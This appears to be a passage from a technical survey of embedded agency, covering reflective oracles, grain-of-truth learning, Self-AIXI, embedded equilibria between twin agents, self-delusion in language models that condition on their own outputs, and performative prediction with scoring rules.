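Demski and Garrabrant take seriously the possibility that there is no fact about what would have happened if a deterministic program had returned something else. On this view, it is enough to look at the five-and-ten problem as a designer, who can try several programs in the agent's place and see that "return 10" earns the most. The designer can do this because whoever states the problem has already separated the agent from the universe, and Demski and Garrabrant remark that making this separation is most of the work.

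They reply that even if the agent invents counterfactuals, real agents do something when they decide, and it usually works. A person who knows they will take the $10 can still imagine taking the $5. If they picture themselves as part of the world, they may conclude something absurd about taking the $5, such as "I'd have to be blind", but this does no harm because they still take the $10. The formal agent can have an equally absurd belief about the $10 bill, and nobody has explained what people do differently.

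The designer's view seems sufficient when the designer knows the problem in advance. A program that faces unforeseen problems must compare its options itself, without seeing the gap. Swapping one program for another can also fail to show which act a given program should choose. For example, a universe might pay a program only if it acts differently from one particular program, B. A designer sees that B earns nothing, while other programs can earn something by taking the act that B doesn't take. But B would earn nothing whichever act it returned, so this gives B no reason to change its choice.

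### Signs that a verdict depends on the act not being taken

If an agent assigns a low value to an act that it never takes, several checks can show whether the value comes from the act itself:

- **Change the payoff.** Replace the $10 bill with a $1,000 bill. The spurious proof still works and the act still seems to lead to nothing, so the verdict can't be based on the bill.
- **Change the default act or the search order.** These belong to the agent's program, so in a universe that responds only to the act they shouldn't affect what the act is worth.
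- **Look for premises about the agent.** "I would only do this if I were damaged" is one warning sign. Another is an argument in *5-and-10*: I maximise money, so if I choose the $5, it must be worth more.
- **Try to prove a different payoff.** If the same premises also show that the act leads to a million dollars, they contradict the supposition that the agent takes it.
- **Check where the data come from.** If the agent has taken the act only while exploring or malfunctioning, its records may not show what would happen if it took the act deliberately.
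- **Substitute a program that always takes the act.** If this program does well, the low value comes from the original agent's reasoning or from something that responds to it. A predictor can be a legitimate reason for the difference, but the graph should then contain an arrow from the agent's rule to the predictor.

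## Giving agents beliefs about themselves that stay consistent

Agents that search for proofs get into trouble because they can become certain of their own acts. Using probabilities lets agents stay uncertain, but two agents that predict each other can still fail to settle on an act. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the coins match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that have each other's code. If each runs the other's code to predict its act, neither finishes, because every simulation contains another. Even if both could predict each other correctly, no pair of acts would be stable, because the loser would have foreseen the loss and shown the other side.

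Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that a program with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program ever stops, can predict ordinary programs but in general can't predict other programs that have the device too. Game theory solves matching pennies by letting the players randomise, but it needs a list of the players and treats them as a special kind of object. To let agents treat other agents as an ordinary part of their surroundings, Fallenstein and colleagues use a different imaginary device, a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can query the same oracle.

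### An oracle that may answer at random

A query consists of a program M and a fraction p between 0 and 1. M may toss coins and query the oracle, but it must stop with probability 1 and return 0 or 1. The query asks whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. There are three rules:

- If the probability that M returns 1 is above p, the oracle answers 1.
- If it is below p, the oracle answers 0.
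- If it is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any fixed probability.

Answers to separate calls are independent, even if the calls ask the same question.

The third rule lets the oracle answer consistently about contrarian programs. Let M query the oracle about itself with p = 1/2 and return the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability r, then M returns 1 with probability 1 − r. If 1 − r were above one half, the first rule would require r = 1, but then M would never return 1. If 1 − r were below one half, the second rule would require r = 0, but then M would always return 1. Therefore r = 1/2, and M returns 1 half the time, which is the case where the third rule allows the oracle to answer at random.

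If the same program queries the oracle with p = 0.3 instead, the only consistent value is r = 0.7, and M returns 1 exactly 30% of the time. A conforming program, which returns whatever the oracle answers about it at p = 1/2, has three consistent values of r, which are 0, 1/2 and 1. Different reflective oracles therefore give different answers about this program, and the rules don't favour any one answer.

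The oracle answers only yes-or-no queries about a probability and never reports the probability itself. If it did, a program could query its own probability of returning 1, return 1 if the number was at most one half, and return 0 otherwise, so no reported number would be correct. With yes-or-no queries, a program can still find another program's probability to any precision by querying 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten queries narrow it down to an interval of about a thousandth. The answers may be random when the queried value p equals the true probability, and this is enough to block the paradox.

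### Why such an oracle exists

A graph shows this for the contrarian program, with r on the horizontal axis and the answer that the rules require on the vertical axis. The required answer is 1 when r is below 1/2 and 0 when r is above it. Neither piece meets the diagonal, where the required answer equals the actual one. The third rule adds a vertical line at r = 1/2, which joins the pieces and crosses the diagonal.

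Fallenstein and colleagues prove the general case in the same way, with infinitely many dimensions instead of one:

1. Take any list that gives each query a probability that the oracle answers 1, and each program a probability that it returns 1.
2. Work out which new lists this one permits. The number for a query has to obey the three rules. The number for a program has to follow from its first step. If it starts by tossing a fair coin, for example, its number is the average of the numbers for the two programs it may turn into.
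3. Check that every list permits at least one list, that any average of two permitted lists is permitted too, and that limits of permitted lists are permitted.
4. A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that some list permits itself. This list describes a reflective oracle.

No program can compute the oracle, because it could then compute the oracle's answer about itself and return the opposite with certainty. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, show that one reflective oracle is limit computable. A program can print a series of guesses that approach each correct answer, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is.

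The method searches a tree of rough oracles. A rough oracle at level k covers only the first k queries, rounds its probabilities to multiples of 1/2ᵏ, and cuts off every program after k steps. One can check in finite time whether a rough oracle breaks the rules, and extend it to the next level if it doesn't. Because the oracle is limit computable, it can't serve as a halting oracle, even though it answers questions about what programs return.

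### From the oracle to Nash equilibria

An agent with two acts, 0 and 1, needs only one query. Let u₀ and u₁ be its expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, if something replaced its output by 0 or by 1. Write a program E that returns 1 with probability

(1 + u₁ − u₀) / 2.

The probability that E returns 1 is above one half exactly when act 1 is better. The agent queries the oracle about E with p = 1/2 and takes the act the oracle returns. If act 0 pays $20 and act 1 pays $15, and $100 counts as a utility of 1, E returns 1 with probability 0.475, so the agent takes act 0. If the acts are equally good, the agent may randomise.

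The same agents can play matching pennies. Let h₁ and h₂ be the probabilities that the first and second player show heads, and count heads as act 1. For the first player, E returns 1 with probability h₂, and for the second with probability 1 − h₁. If h₂ were above one half, the first player would always show heads, so the second would always show tails and h₂ would be 0, a contradiction. A value below one half leads to a similar contradiction. Both players therefore show heads half the time, and the oracle supplies the randomness.

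Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the actions of such agents form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle satisfies its rules for their queries. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs arises from some reflective oracle. In a game where two drivers need only keep to the same side of the road, one oracle leads both to keep left and another leads both to keep right. The oracle acts as a convention that the agents share without having agreed on it.

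Because E replaces only the agent's own output, these are causal agents, and twins who use this method both defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

### The grain of truth

The agents so far know one another's code. An agent that has to learn how others behave starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the processes it may face. If the prior gives the true process a positive probability, it contains a grain of truth. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities, with probability 1, even if the process keeps changing. If the prior gives the true process a probability of 1/1,000, the total expected error over all time is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used the convergence result to show that such agents in a repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium.

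It is hard to find a prior that includes agents who use the same kind of prior. Leike and colleagues give a small example that works, in which two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent considers only policies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any mixture of these policies is another policy of the same kind, so each agent's actual behaviour is among the policies the other considers. Adding tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, removes this grain of truth because the best response is then no longer in the set.

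Adding the new best response as well may not solve the problem. Meulemans and colleagues explain that this changes the other agent's beliefs, and hence its best response, which may then be missing too. AIXI also can't be among its own hypotheses, which is the same problem on a larger scale.

Leike and colleagues solve the problem by letting every hypothesis query a reflective oracle. A program with the oracle can compute a weighted average over all such programs, so an agent that plans with this average is itself one of the hypotheses. Their class contains all computable policies and the best responses for a wide range of priors over the class.

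If the agents don't know the rules of their environment either, a grain of truth isn't enough. A single wrong act may do permanent damage, so an agent whose prior makes some act look dangerous may never try it. Leike and colleagues show that agents do better with Thompson sampling, in which they draw one hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and act for a while as if it were true. These agents approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable environment.

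### Agents that predict their own later acts

Most of these agents have beliefs about others but don't need any about themselves. In 2023, Catt and co-authors introduced Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own behaviour. It has one set of beliefs about the environment and another about which policy it is running. AIXI plans its whole future at every step, whereas Self-AIXI picks the action with the highest expected value, assuming it will afterwards behave as it predicts.

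At first this amounts to looking one step ahead. But the agent's history then contains acts chosen this way, and its self-model learns to predict more of them. Looking one step ahead with the updated self-model is like looking two steps ahead, and so on. Catt and co-authors showed that Self-AIXI comes to act as well as AIXI if two conditions hold. First, the self-model must contain a grain of truth, meaning that Self-AIXI's real policy is among the policies it includes. Second, the self-model must not be much worse at predicting good behaviour after an act the agent wouldn't normally take than after one it would.

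They didn't prove that the first condition can hold. Meulemans and colleagues and, independently, Cole Wyeth and co-authors showed in 2025 that it can, using reflective oracles. Catt and co-authors conjectured that the second condition holds for all reasonable classes of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues disprove this by constructing a computable environment, and a way of measuring how simple a program is, for which Self-AIXI never learns to act optimally despite having a grain of truth. The same can happen to any agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead. An agent avoids this failure by looking further and further ahead as time passes.

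Self-AIXI keeps its two sets of beliefs separate, so it learns nothing from its own acts about other agents that resemble it. The joint version of AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter studied in 2025 has a single set of beliefs about the whole sequence of acts and percepts. Its hypotheses are processes whose probabilities a program can approach from below. The agent's own behaviour isn't such a process, so the agent has no grain of truth. Wyeth and Hutter prove that it fails to learn certain incomputable sequences of acts and percepts that an adversary could construct.

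### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues also use one set of beliefs, but choose the hypotheses so that the agent is among them. Each hypothesis is a universe λ, which gives a probability to every possible history of the agent's acts and percepts. The agent's overall prediction ρ is the average of all universes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each is. It splits into two parts:

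- The self-model, ρ(a | h), is the probability of the next act a, given the history h.
- The environment model, ρ(e | h, a), is the probability of the next percept e, given the history and the act.

The agent updates its beliefs twice per step. After it acts, it multiplies the weight w of each universe by the probability that this universe gave to the act,

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h),

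and it does the same with the percept when that arrives. An agent of the ordinary kind makes only the second update. The first lets an act count as evidence about the rest of the world.

To choose, the agent replaces the self-model with each candidate policy π in turn and picks the policy with the highest expected reward. The self-model therefore doesn't influence the choice of an agent that plans its whole future, but it still becomes accurate because the agent keeps correcting it based on its own actions. Agents that look only a few steps ahead, such as Self-AIXI, use the self-model to predict what they will do after those steps.

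The convergence theorem requires only that, for some constant C > 0, the agent's prediction ρ gives every history at least C times its true probability. This holds whenever the true universe is among the hypotheses, with C equal to its prior weight. The agent's predictions of its own acts and of everything else then converge to the true probabilities, with probability 1. The theorem doesn't require the world to be stationary, so it also applies when other agents are learning.

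The true universe now includes the agent, so changing the agent's prior or planning method changes its behavior and therefore which universe is true. The condition that the prior contain the true universe is circular, because the prior affects the policy and the policy affects which universe the prior must contain. Nobody can satisfy this condition by first finding the true universe and then adding it to the prior.

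Reflective oracles close this loop, as they did for the earlier agents. Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative oracle that answers questions about ρ itself, such as whether the next bit of the history is 1 with a probability above p. Suppose a program returns 1 with probability 0.4, returns 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. A reflective oracle may treat the program's probability of returning 1 as any number between 0.4 and 0.7. The new oracle avoids this arbitrary choice by leaving out the cases that run forever, but it requires all agents to share one prior and look only a limited number of steps ahead.

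### Twins who have to find out that they are twins

The two updates matter in the twin prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Meulemans and colleagues consider two identical agents who play repeatedly, care only about the current round, and don't know that they are identical. Each agent initially believes that the other is an exact copy with probability α, and that otherwise the other's policy was drawn separately from the same pool of policies.

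Suppose an agent currently gives probability s to facing a copy, and a policy from the pool that fits the history so far cooperates next with probability c. If the agent cooperates, a copy does too, and a stranger does with probability c. If the agent defects, only a stranger may cooperate. The expected payoffs are

cooperate: 2 × [s + (1 − s)c]

defect: 1 + 2(1 − s)c

Cooperating is better by 2s − 1, so the agent cooperates if it thinks the other is more likely than not a copy.

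Let α be 0.2, so that both agents start by defecting. Each then sees the other make the same choice, which is more likely if they are copies. If m is the probability that a policy from the pool would have defected in every round so far, the history has probability m if the agents are copies and m² if they are strangers. Suppose 10% of the pool always defects against a defector, and half of the other policies still defecting switch to cooperation each round.

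| Rounds of mutual defection | m | Probability of facing a copy | Next act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | defect |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | defect |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.43 | defect |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.54 | cooperate |

Both cooperate from the fourth round on. If α is 1/11 or less, they defect forever, because m never falls below 0.1 and the evidence never becomes strong enough. In both cases, their predictions about what actually happens converge to the truth.

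The outcome thus depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α on grounds of simplicity, because describing a universe with two copies of one agent takes about half as many bits as describing one with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that a prior favouring short programs always links the agent's policy with its environment, whichever programming language is used to measure length. However, the argument requires α to exceed the threshold for a particular game, and the proof shows only that some universes have strong links.

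Linked beliefs help with prediction whatever one thinks of cooperation. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely policies, α is one half, and the two agents are copies. The bound on total prediction error is then about 11 bits for an agent with linked beliefs, compared with about 20 bits for an agent that keeps separate beliefs about itself and the other.

### Whether the evidential reading follows

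A causal theorist can accept every number in the table and still defect in every round, as in a single game between twins. Both readings can be calculated from the same ρ, so the universes and the convergence theorem don't support one over the other. The agent gets the causal version by skipping the first update for acts it considers while planning.

Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential version because it gives agents ways to cooperate that causal agents don't have, and because it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions. The first reason won't persuade anyone who thinks defecting against a twin is correct, and the second is about convenience. So the framework assumes the evidential reading, although its introduction presents the similarity between agents as a reason to consider that reading rational. The similarity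 justifies linked beliefs, but people on both sides of the dispute can hold such beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues leave out functional decision theory because they find it hard to formalise for sequences of choices.

It may also be impossible to tell from an agent's behaviour which reading it uses. An agent that must learn how its environment works could believe that a mechanism copies its act and presents the copy as the other player's move. It would then cooperate with its twin for causal reasons, using the same calculation and the same threshold for α as an agent that treats its act as evidence of the twin's move. The two agents differ only in that the first believes its act causes the twin's move, which is false in this game.

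### Acts that the self-model rules out

The environment model ρ(e | h, a) is undefined if the self-model assigns zero probability to act a. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a grain of uncertainty, meaning that ρ assigns every finite history a positive probability. Adding one universe in which everything happens at random, including the agent's acts, is enough to guarantee this.

But if the agent always cooperates, its probability of defecting approaches zero. To define what it believes about defecting in the limit, Meulemans and colleagues take a sequence of beliefs that give defection a positive probability ε, and let ε shrink. In their example, both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. However small ε is, an agent that defects is sure that the other defects too. Defecting is therefore worth 1 and cooperating 2, so the agent cooperates.

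In another sequence, both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and the agent alone defects with probability ε. This has the same limit, in which both always cooperate. Under this sequence, however, an agent that defects is sure that the other cooperates, so defecting is worth 3 and cooperation is no longer the best response. Positive probabilities prevent 0/0, but the value of the untaken act depends on which sequence is used, and the agent's actual behaviour doesn't determine which one is right.

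If the agents also have to learn their rewards, the problem becomes much worse. An agent may believe that any departure from its habits leads to disaster. The belief keeps the agent from departing, so, as with a spurious counterfactual, it is never tested. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for every environment and every combination of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that match everything the agents observe and make each policy a best response. Accurate predictions of what happens are therefore compatible with any deterministic behaviour. They suggest exploration as a remedy and mention Thompson sampling, but leave adapting it to embedded agents for later work.

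### Equilibria for agents with linked beliefs

In a Nash equilibrium, each player considers changing its own policy while all the others stay fixed. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives that drop the assumption that the others stay fixed. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what the others would do if it acted differently. These beliefs must match the actual probabilities of everything that happens. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also share one account of what would follow from acts they don't take. This account is a probability distribution over the universes that the situation allows, and somebody outside the game has to supply it. For twins, it might give probability only to universes in which both have the same policy.

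| | Nash equilibrium | Embedded equilibrium | Subjective embedded equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the others do if I change my act | the same as before | whatever the shared account implies | whatever I believe |
| Mutual defection between twins | yes | yes, for a suitable account | yes |
| Mutual cooperation between twins | no | yes, for a suitable account | yes |

Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium under an account that holds the other agents' policies fixed. In repeated games where every agent sees all actions and knows its own payoffs, embedded agents that satisfy both grain conditions end up close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they also share the same prior predictions, their behaviour ends up close to that of an embedded equilibrium.

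The subjective version combines Kalai and Lehrer's work with Spohn's dependency equilibria. Spohn drops the assumption that players choose independently. A dependency equilibrium is a joint distribution over all players' acts in which every act a player takes with positive probability maximizes that player's expected utility conditional on the act. Spohn handles acts of probability zero by taking a limit of positive distributions.

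The prisoner's dilemma has many dependency equilibria. Let x be the probability that the other player cooperates if I do, and y the probability that the other cooperates if I defect. Cooperating is worth 2x and defecting 1 + 2y, so a player may do either if x − y = 1/2. This holds, for example, if both cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 1/8. Then x is 3/4 and y is 1/4, and both acts are worth 1.5. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are also dependency equilibria.

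Spohn justifies the dependence between the players with his reflexive decision theory, which allows causal links between their decision processes. Meulemans and colleagues keep the form of the equilibrium but justify the dependence by the agents' beliefs about running similar code. They also describe how agents could learn to reach such an equilibrium.

### What a model of actual behaviour leaves out

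An environment model extracted from joint predictions can be much poorer than one built separately. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of model. An environment model predicts observations for any sequence of acts, an agent model predicts acts for any sequence of observations, and a joint model predicts the acts and observations that the agent and environment produce together. Each model has one state for every group of histories that lead to the same predictions, so the number of states measures how much memory the model needs.

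In their example, the environment contains a hidden bit. One act resets the bit with a fair coin toss, and another leaves it unchanged. After either act, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. If each reading is right 80% of the time, then after a reset and a reading of 1, the bit is 1 with probability 0.8. If the agent keeps the bit and reads 1 again, the probability rises to 0.94, then to 0.985, and each further reading of 1 raises it again. An environment model for arbitrary acts therefore needs infinitely many states.

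The agent in the example never keeps the bit more than twice in a row, so it never has more than three readings of the same bit. The joint model and the agent model each need only finitely many states. But the joint model can't predict what ten readings would reveal, because the agent never takes them. Baltieri and colleagues prove that a joint model determines the part of the environment model that covers continuations the agent and environment can produce. Predicting the results of other acts requires information that the joint behaviour doesn't contain. A grain of uncertainty fills this gap with whatever the prior happens to contain.

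### Solving for consistent beliefs in a small model

Nobody can run a reflective oracle, but its rules give a consistency condition that a modeller can use on paper. Every prediction in the model has to match what happens when all agents act on the predictions, and an answer may be random only if the probability it concerns lies exactly at the threshold. With a few yes-or-no predictions, one can find the solutions by hand:

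1. Write down every query that some agent or predictor makes, and give the probability of a "yes" an unknown value.
2. Express the probability that each query asks about in terms of these unknowns.
3. For each query, consider three cases: the answer is always yes, always no, or random because the probability equals the threshold.
4. Keep the combinations of cases in which all equations hold.

In one version of Death in Damascus, Death relies only on the oracle, and goes to Aleppo if the oracle answers that you are more likely than not to go there. Surviving is worth 1, and the journey to Aleppo subtracts 0.4. You go to Aleppo with probability a, and Death goes there with probability d. Going is worth 0.6 − d and staying is worth d, so a causal agent goes if d is below 0.3 and stays if d is above 0.3.

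If a is above one half, Death is sure to be in Aleppo, so you should stay in Damascus, which makes a 0. If a is below one half, Death is sure to be in Damascus, so you should go to Aleppo, which makes a 1. Both cases contradict their assumptions, so a must be 1/2. Death may then randomise, but you may randomise only if both cities are worth the same to you, which requires d = 0.3. So you go to Aleppo half the time, Death goes there 30% of the time, and each city is worth 0.3 to you.

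Death finds you with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. In the earlier version, we assumed Death was right 90% of the time. Here the oracle gives Death your correct probability of going, but your act depends on a separate random answer, which Death can't foresee. A modeller who wants a better predictor has to connect the two answers, for example with a shared source of randomness.

For larger cases, Fallenstein and colleagues show how to turn the problem into a game and solve it with any algorithm for Nash equilibria. This works for a finite set of queries if the programs involved query the oracle only about members of the set, and at most a fixed number of times B. Each query has one player, and the probability that this player chooses act 1 becomes the probability that the oracle answers 1. The player's payoff for act 1 is the probability that the program returns 1, and the payoff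 for act 0 is the threshold p.

A program may query the oracle about itself, and the player for that query would then affect its own payoff. To avoid this, the payoff depends on copies of the player instead. Other players play a form of matching pennies against the copies, which forces each copy to choose act 1 with the same probability as the original. For the contrarian program, the game has three players: the original, one copy and one opponent. If the copy chooses act 1 with probability r, the original's payoff is 1 − r for act 1 and 1/2 for act 0, so in equilibrium r is 1/2.

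With n queries, the game has n × (2B + 1) players, each with two acts. Ten queries and at most three calls per program (B = 3) give 70 players. A solver that stops at the first equilibrium it finds may return any of the three answers for the conforming program, so the modeller should look for the others before relying on one.

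## Drawing the graph for a language model that predicts itself

A language model's predictions about itself come from training, with no oracle to keep them consistent. Developers adjust the numbers inside a network, called its weights, until it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well across a huge amount of text. To make the network act, they draw a token at random from its predictions, add it to the text, and repeat. From then on, the network bases its predictions on text that it partly wrote.

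A causal graph of a language model that predicts itself has to show who wrote each piece of text, what a prediction affects once people can read it, and what the model's running copies have in common.

### Orders that seem to prove what is on the menu

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) begin with an imagined fast-food assistant. A customer tells it twice that there are only tacos, and each time it goes back to announcing cheeseburgers. The researchers trace the error to how the model uses its own output.

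Suppose cheeseburgers are on the menu with probability 0.5. The training text records experts who can see the menu and who order a cheeseburger exactly when it is listed, but the text doesn't include the menu. The model correctly learns that half of the records contain an order, and that the kitchen always delivers a cheeseburger when an expert orders one.

Now the model has to place the order. It can't see the menu, so it orders a cheeseburger with probability 0.5. To predict what the kitchen will do, it conditions on the text so far, which now contains an order:

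P(on the menu | order) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.

The model now predicts a delivery with certainty, but half of its orders will fail. If it had happened not to order, it would have predicted with equal certainty that there were no cheeseburgers. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. They fix it by treating the model's own output as an intervention, which cuts the arrow from the menu to the order and gives P(on the menu | do(order)) = 0.5.

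This has little to do with the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. The graph of the experts has an arrow from the menu to the order, but the graph of the deployed model doesn't, so an evidential theorist who uses the right graph also gets 0.5. The do-operator is a way to get the right answer from a model of somebody else's behaviour.

Sampling the token adds no information about the menu, even if the weights contain some knowledge about this restaurant. The model's probability of ordering would already reflect that knowledge, and the token depends only on this probability and a random number.

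Over many steps, the error can outweigh real evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulate a slot machine with five arms, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that imitates the expert doesn't know which arm is best. Suppose it pulls arm 3 and wins nothing:

- The loss is three times as likely if some other arm is best, so it divides the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by 3.
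- An expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best, so a model that conditions on its own pull multiplies the same odds by 6.

The odds therefore double, so the model's probability that arm 3 is best rises from 20% to 33% after a losing pull, when it should fall to about 8%. In one of the published runs, the model pulled the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20, even though that arm paid out only five times. The model settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs where it conditioned on past pulls, but ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three runs where it treated them as interventions.

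Self-delusion is a small problem if the model can observe most of what the experts knew. In the first example, pasting the menu into the conversation removes the problem. It is a larger problem when the experts relied on information that the text leaves out. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that lacks the information to identify a research paper's author and outputs "Maxwell". The text now names Maxwell as the author, and people who name a paper's author in writing usually know who it is, so the model then predicts "Maxwell" with more confidence.

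Current models are still sensitive to what their own reasoning appears to contain. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment on agents that choose moves on a grid. The experimenters cut off the agent's reasoning partway and added a sentence claiming that a second look at the grid showed a different move was correct. If the agent's probability for the move it eventually made had been below 0.7, the added sentence changed its preferred move every time. If that probability had been at least 0.95, the sentence still did so in 62.5% of cases. The experimenters used similar sentences that named no move as a control, and the paper attributes the effect mainly to the content of the added claim.

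The agent treated a report of a second look at the grid as an actual observation, though nobody had looked again. But the experimenters wrote that report. A model that wrote such a sentence unaided might have done some useful computation first, so the result doesn't show how often models mislead themselves.

### What training on the model's own interactions changes

Suppose a share w of the training records comes from the model's own sessions, including what the kitchen actually did, and the rest comes from experts. Among all records with an order, cheeseburgers are then on the menu in a fraction

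1 − w/2.

This is 1 with only expert records, 0.75 with equal shares, and 0.5 with only the model's own sessions. Mixed records therefore give a number that is wrong for both the expert's orders and the model's own, unless the text shows who placed the order. If it does, the model can learn to treat only an expert's order as proof.

The new records need to include the kitchen's replies, because training on only the model's statements about the menu reinforces the error. Ortega and colleagues warn that this happens when a model's text ends up in web pages that developers use for the next round of training.

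They also propose counterfactual teaching, a training method that avoids the error from the start. The model samples its own act, and the session continues from there. An expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what they would have done at that point, and training makes the model more likely to choose the expert's act. On the slot machine, the expert names the same best arm whichever arm the model has just pulled, so the model's own pulls don't help it predict the expert. It learns to ignore them and use only the payouts. Recorded demonstrations can't provide this training, because they don't show what would have followed a different act.

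Douglas and colleagues tested the simpler approach of training on the model's own sessions. A small network had to open a padlock by setting 15 switches. Ten switches always had the same correct positions, and the other five varied from game to game. The training games came from experts who knew the whole code, so the lock always opened once the last switches had been set. The network therefore predicted that the lock would open even after it had guessed. Further training on its own games taught the network that its guesses often fail. The KL divergence between its prediction and the truth, which is 0 for a perfect match, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The network did not learn to guess better, and its accuracy at finding the code hardly changed, going from 16.3% to 17.1%.

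A model can also be wrong about its own later acts. In another of their examples, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times in a row. Three diamonds always win, a sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. The model is trained on games by players who choose at random. In these games, the probability of starting with a diamond and winning is 1/8, and the probability of starting with a heart and winning is 1/4. When asked for the first move of a winning game, the model therefore chooses a diamond only one third of the time.

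But after a first diamond, the same model would win every time, because the only winning games that start with a diamond continue with two more. The model's first move reflects how the random players would have continued, rather than how the model itself would. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. A false self-model of this kind could also mislead Self-AIXI.

Retraining on the model's own winning games corrects this error gradually. Each round doubles the odds of a diamond on the first move:

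| Rounds of retraining | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 67% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 75% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 83% |
| 3 | 4/5 | 90% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to an optimal policy if the original players take each act some of the time. In an experiment with tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it went first. Their measure of incoherence didn't fall steadily during these rounds, and the theorem guarantees only that it goes to zero in the limit. Both experiments used very small networks and simple games.

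### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A model's output can also change the world it describes. Suppose a model publishes a probability p for some event, and people's reactions make the actual probability f(p). The forecast is accurate if p = f(p). For some functions f, no p satisfies this equation, and a yes-or-no prediction can likewise be wrong whichever answer the model announces.

- A petition is more likely to reach its target if people expect it to succeed, with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.
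- A bank has two large depositors. Each withdraws with probability p, independently of the other, and the bank fails if both do. This gives f(p) = p².
- Health officials order social distancing if the forecast of an outbreak is above one half, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. Without it the outbreak is certain. So f(p) = 1 if p is at most one half, and f(p) = 0 otherwise.

| Event | Forecasts that come true | Starting at 50% and then always announcing the last actual probability |
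|---|---|---|
| Petition succeeds | 60% | 55%, 57.5%, 58.75%, approaching 60% |
| Bank fails | 0% and 100% | 25%, 6.25%, 0.4%, approaching 0% |
| Outbreak | none | 100%, 0%, 100%, 0%, without end |

The outbreak example, from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025), has no solution because the officials' response jumps. A continuous response, as with the predicted breathing rate, always has a solution but may have several. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's forecast of a bank run that would be accurate at 10%, 60% or 90%. If the newspaper keeps announcing the actual probability that resulted from its last forecast, the forecasts lead to 10% when they start below 60%, and to 90% when they start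 above it.

Perdomo et al. (2020) introduced a general theory of such cases, called performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) surveys the work that followed. The theory represents the environment as a distribution map, which gives the data that results from deploying a particular model. A model is performatively stable if no other model would better predict the data that the first model produces. A model is performatively optimal if its error on the data it produces is lower than every other model's error on the data that model would produce.

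The petition shows how different these can be. Use the Brier score, which penalises a forecast p by (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event has probability q, the expected penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures the forecaster's error, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. Normally a forecaster can reduce only the first, so honest forecasts score best. Here q depends on p. Announcing 60% is honest and stable, with an expected penalty of 0.24. Announcing 100% makes the actual probability 80%, with an expected penalty of 0.20. The forecaster does best by claiming certainty because this makes the event more predictable.

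Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which only the honest forecast has the best expected score when forecasts have no influence, has this problem for some response curve. One such rule is the logarithmic score, the standard training objective for language models. If there are only two outcomes and the effect of forecasts has a known limit, a specially designed rule can keep the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth, but it has to penalize the same error vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule achieves this. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the actual distribution, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities.

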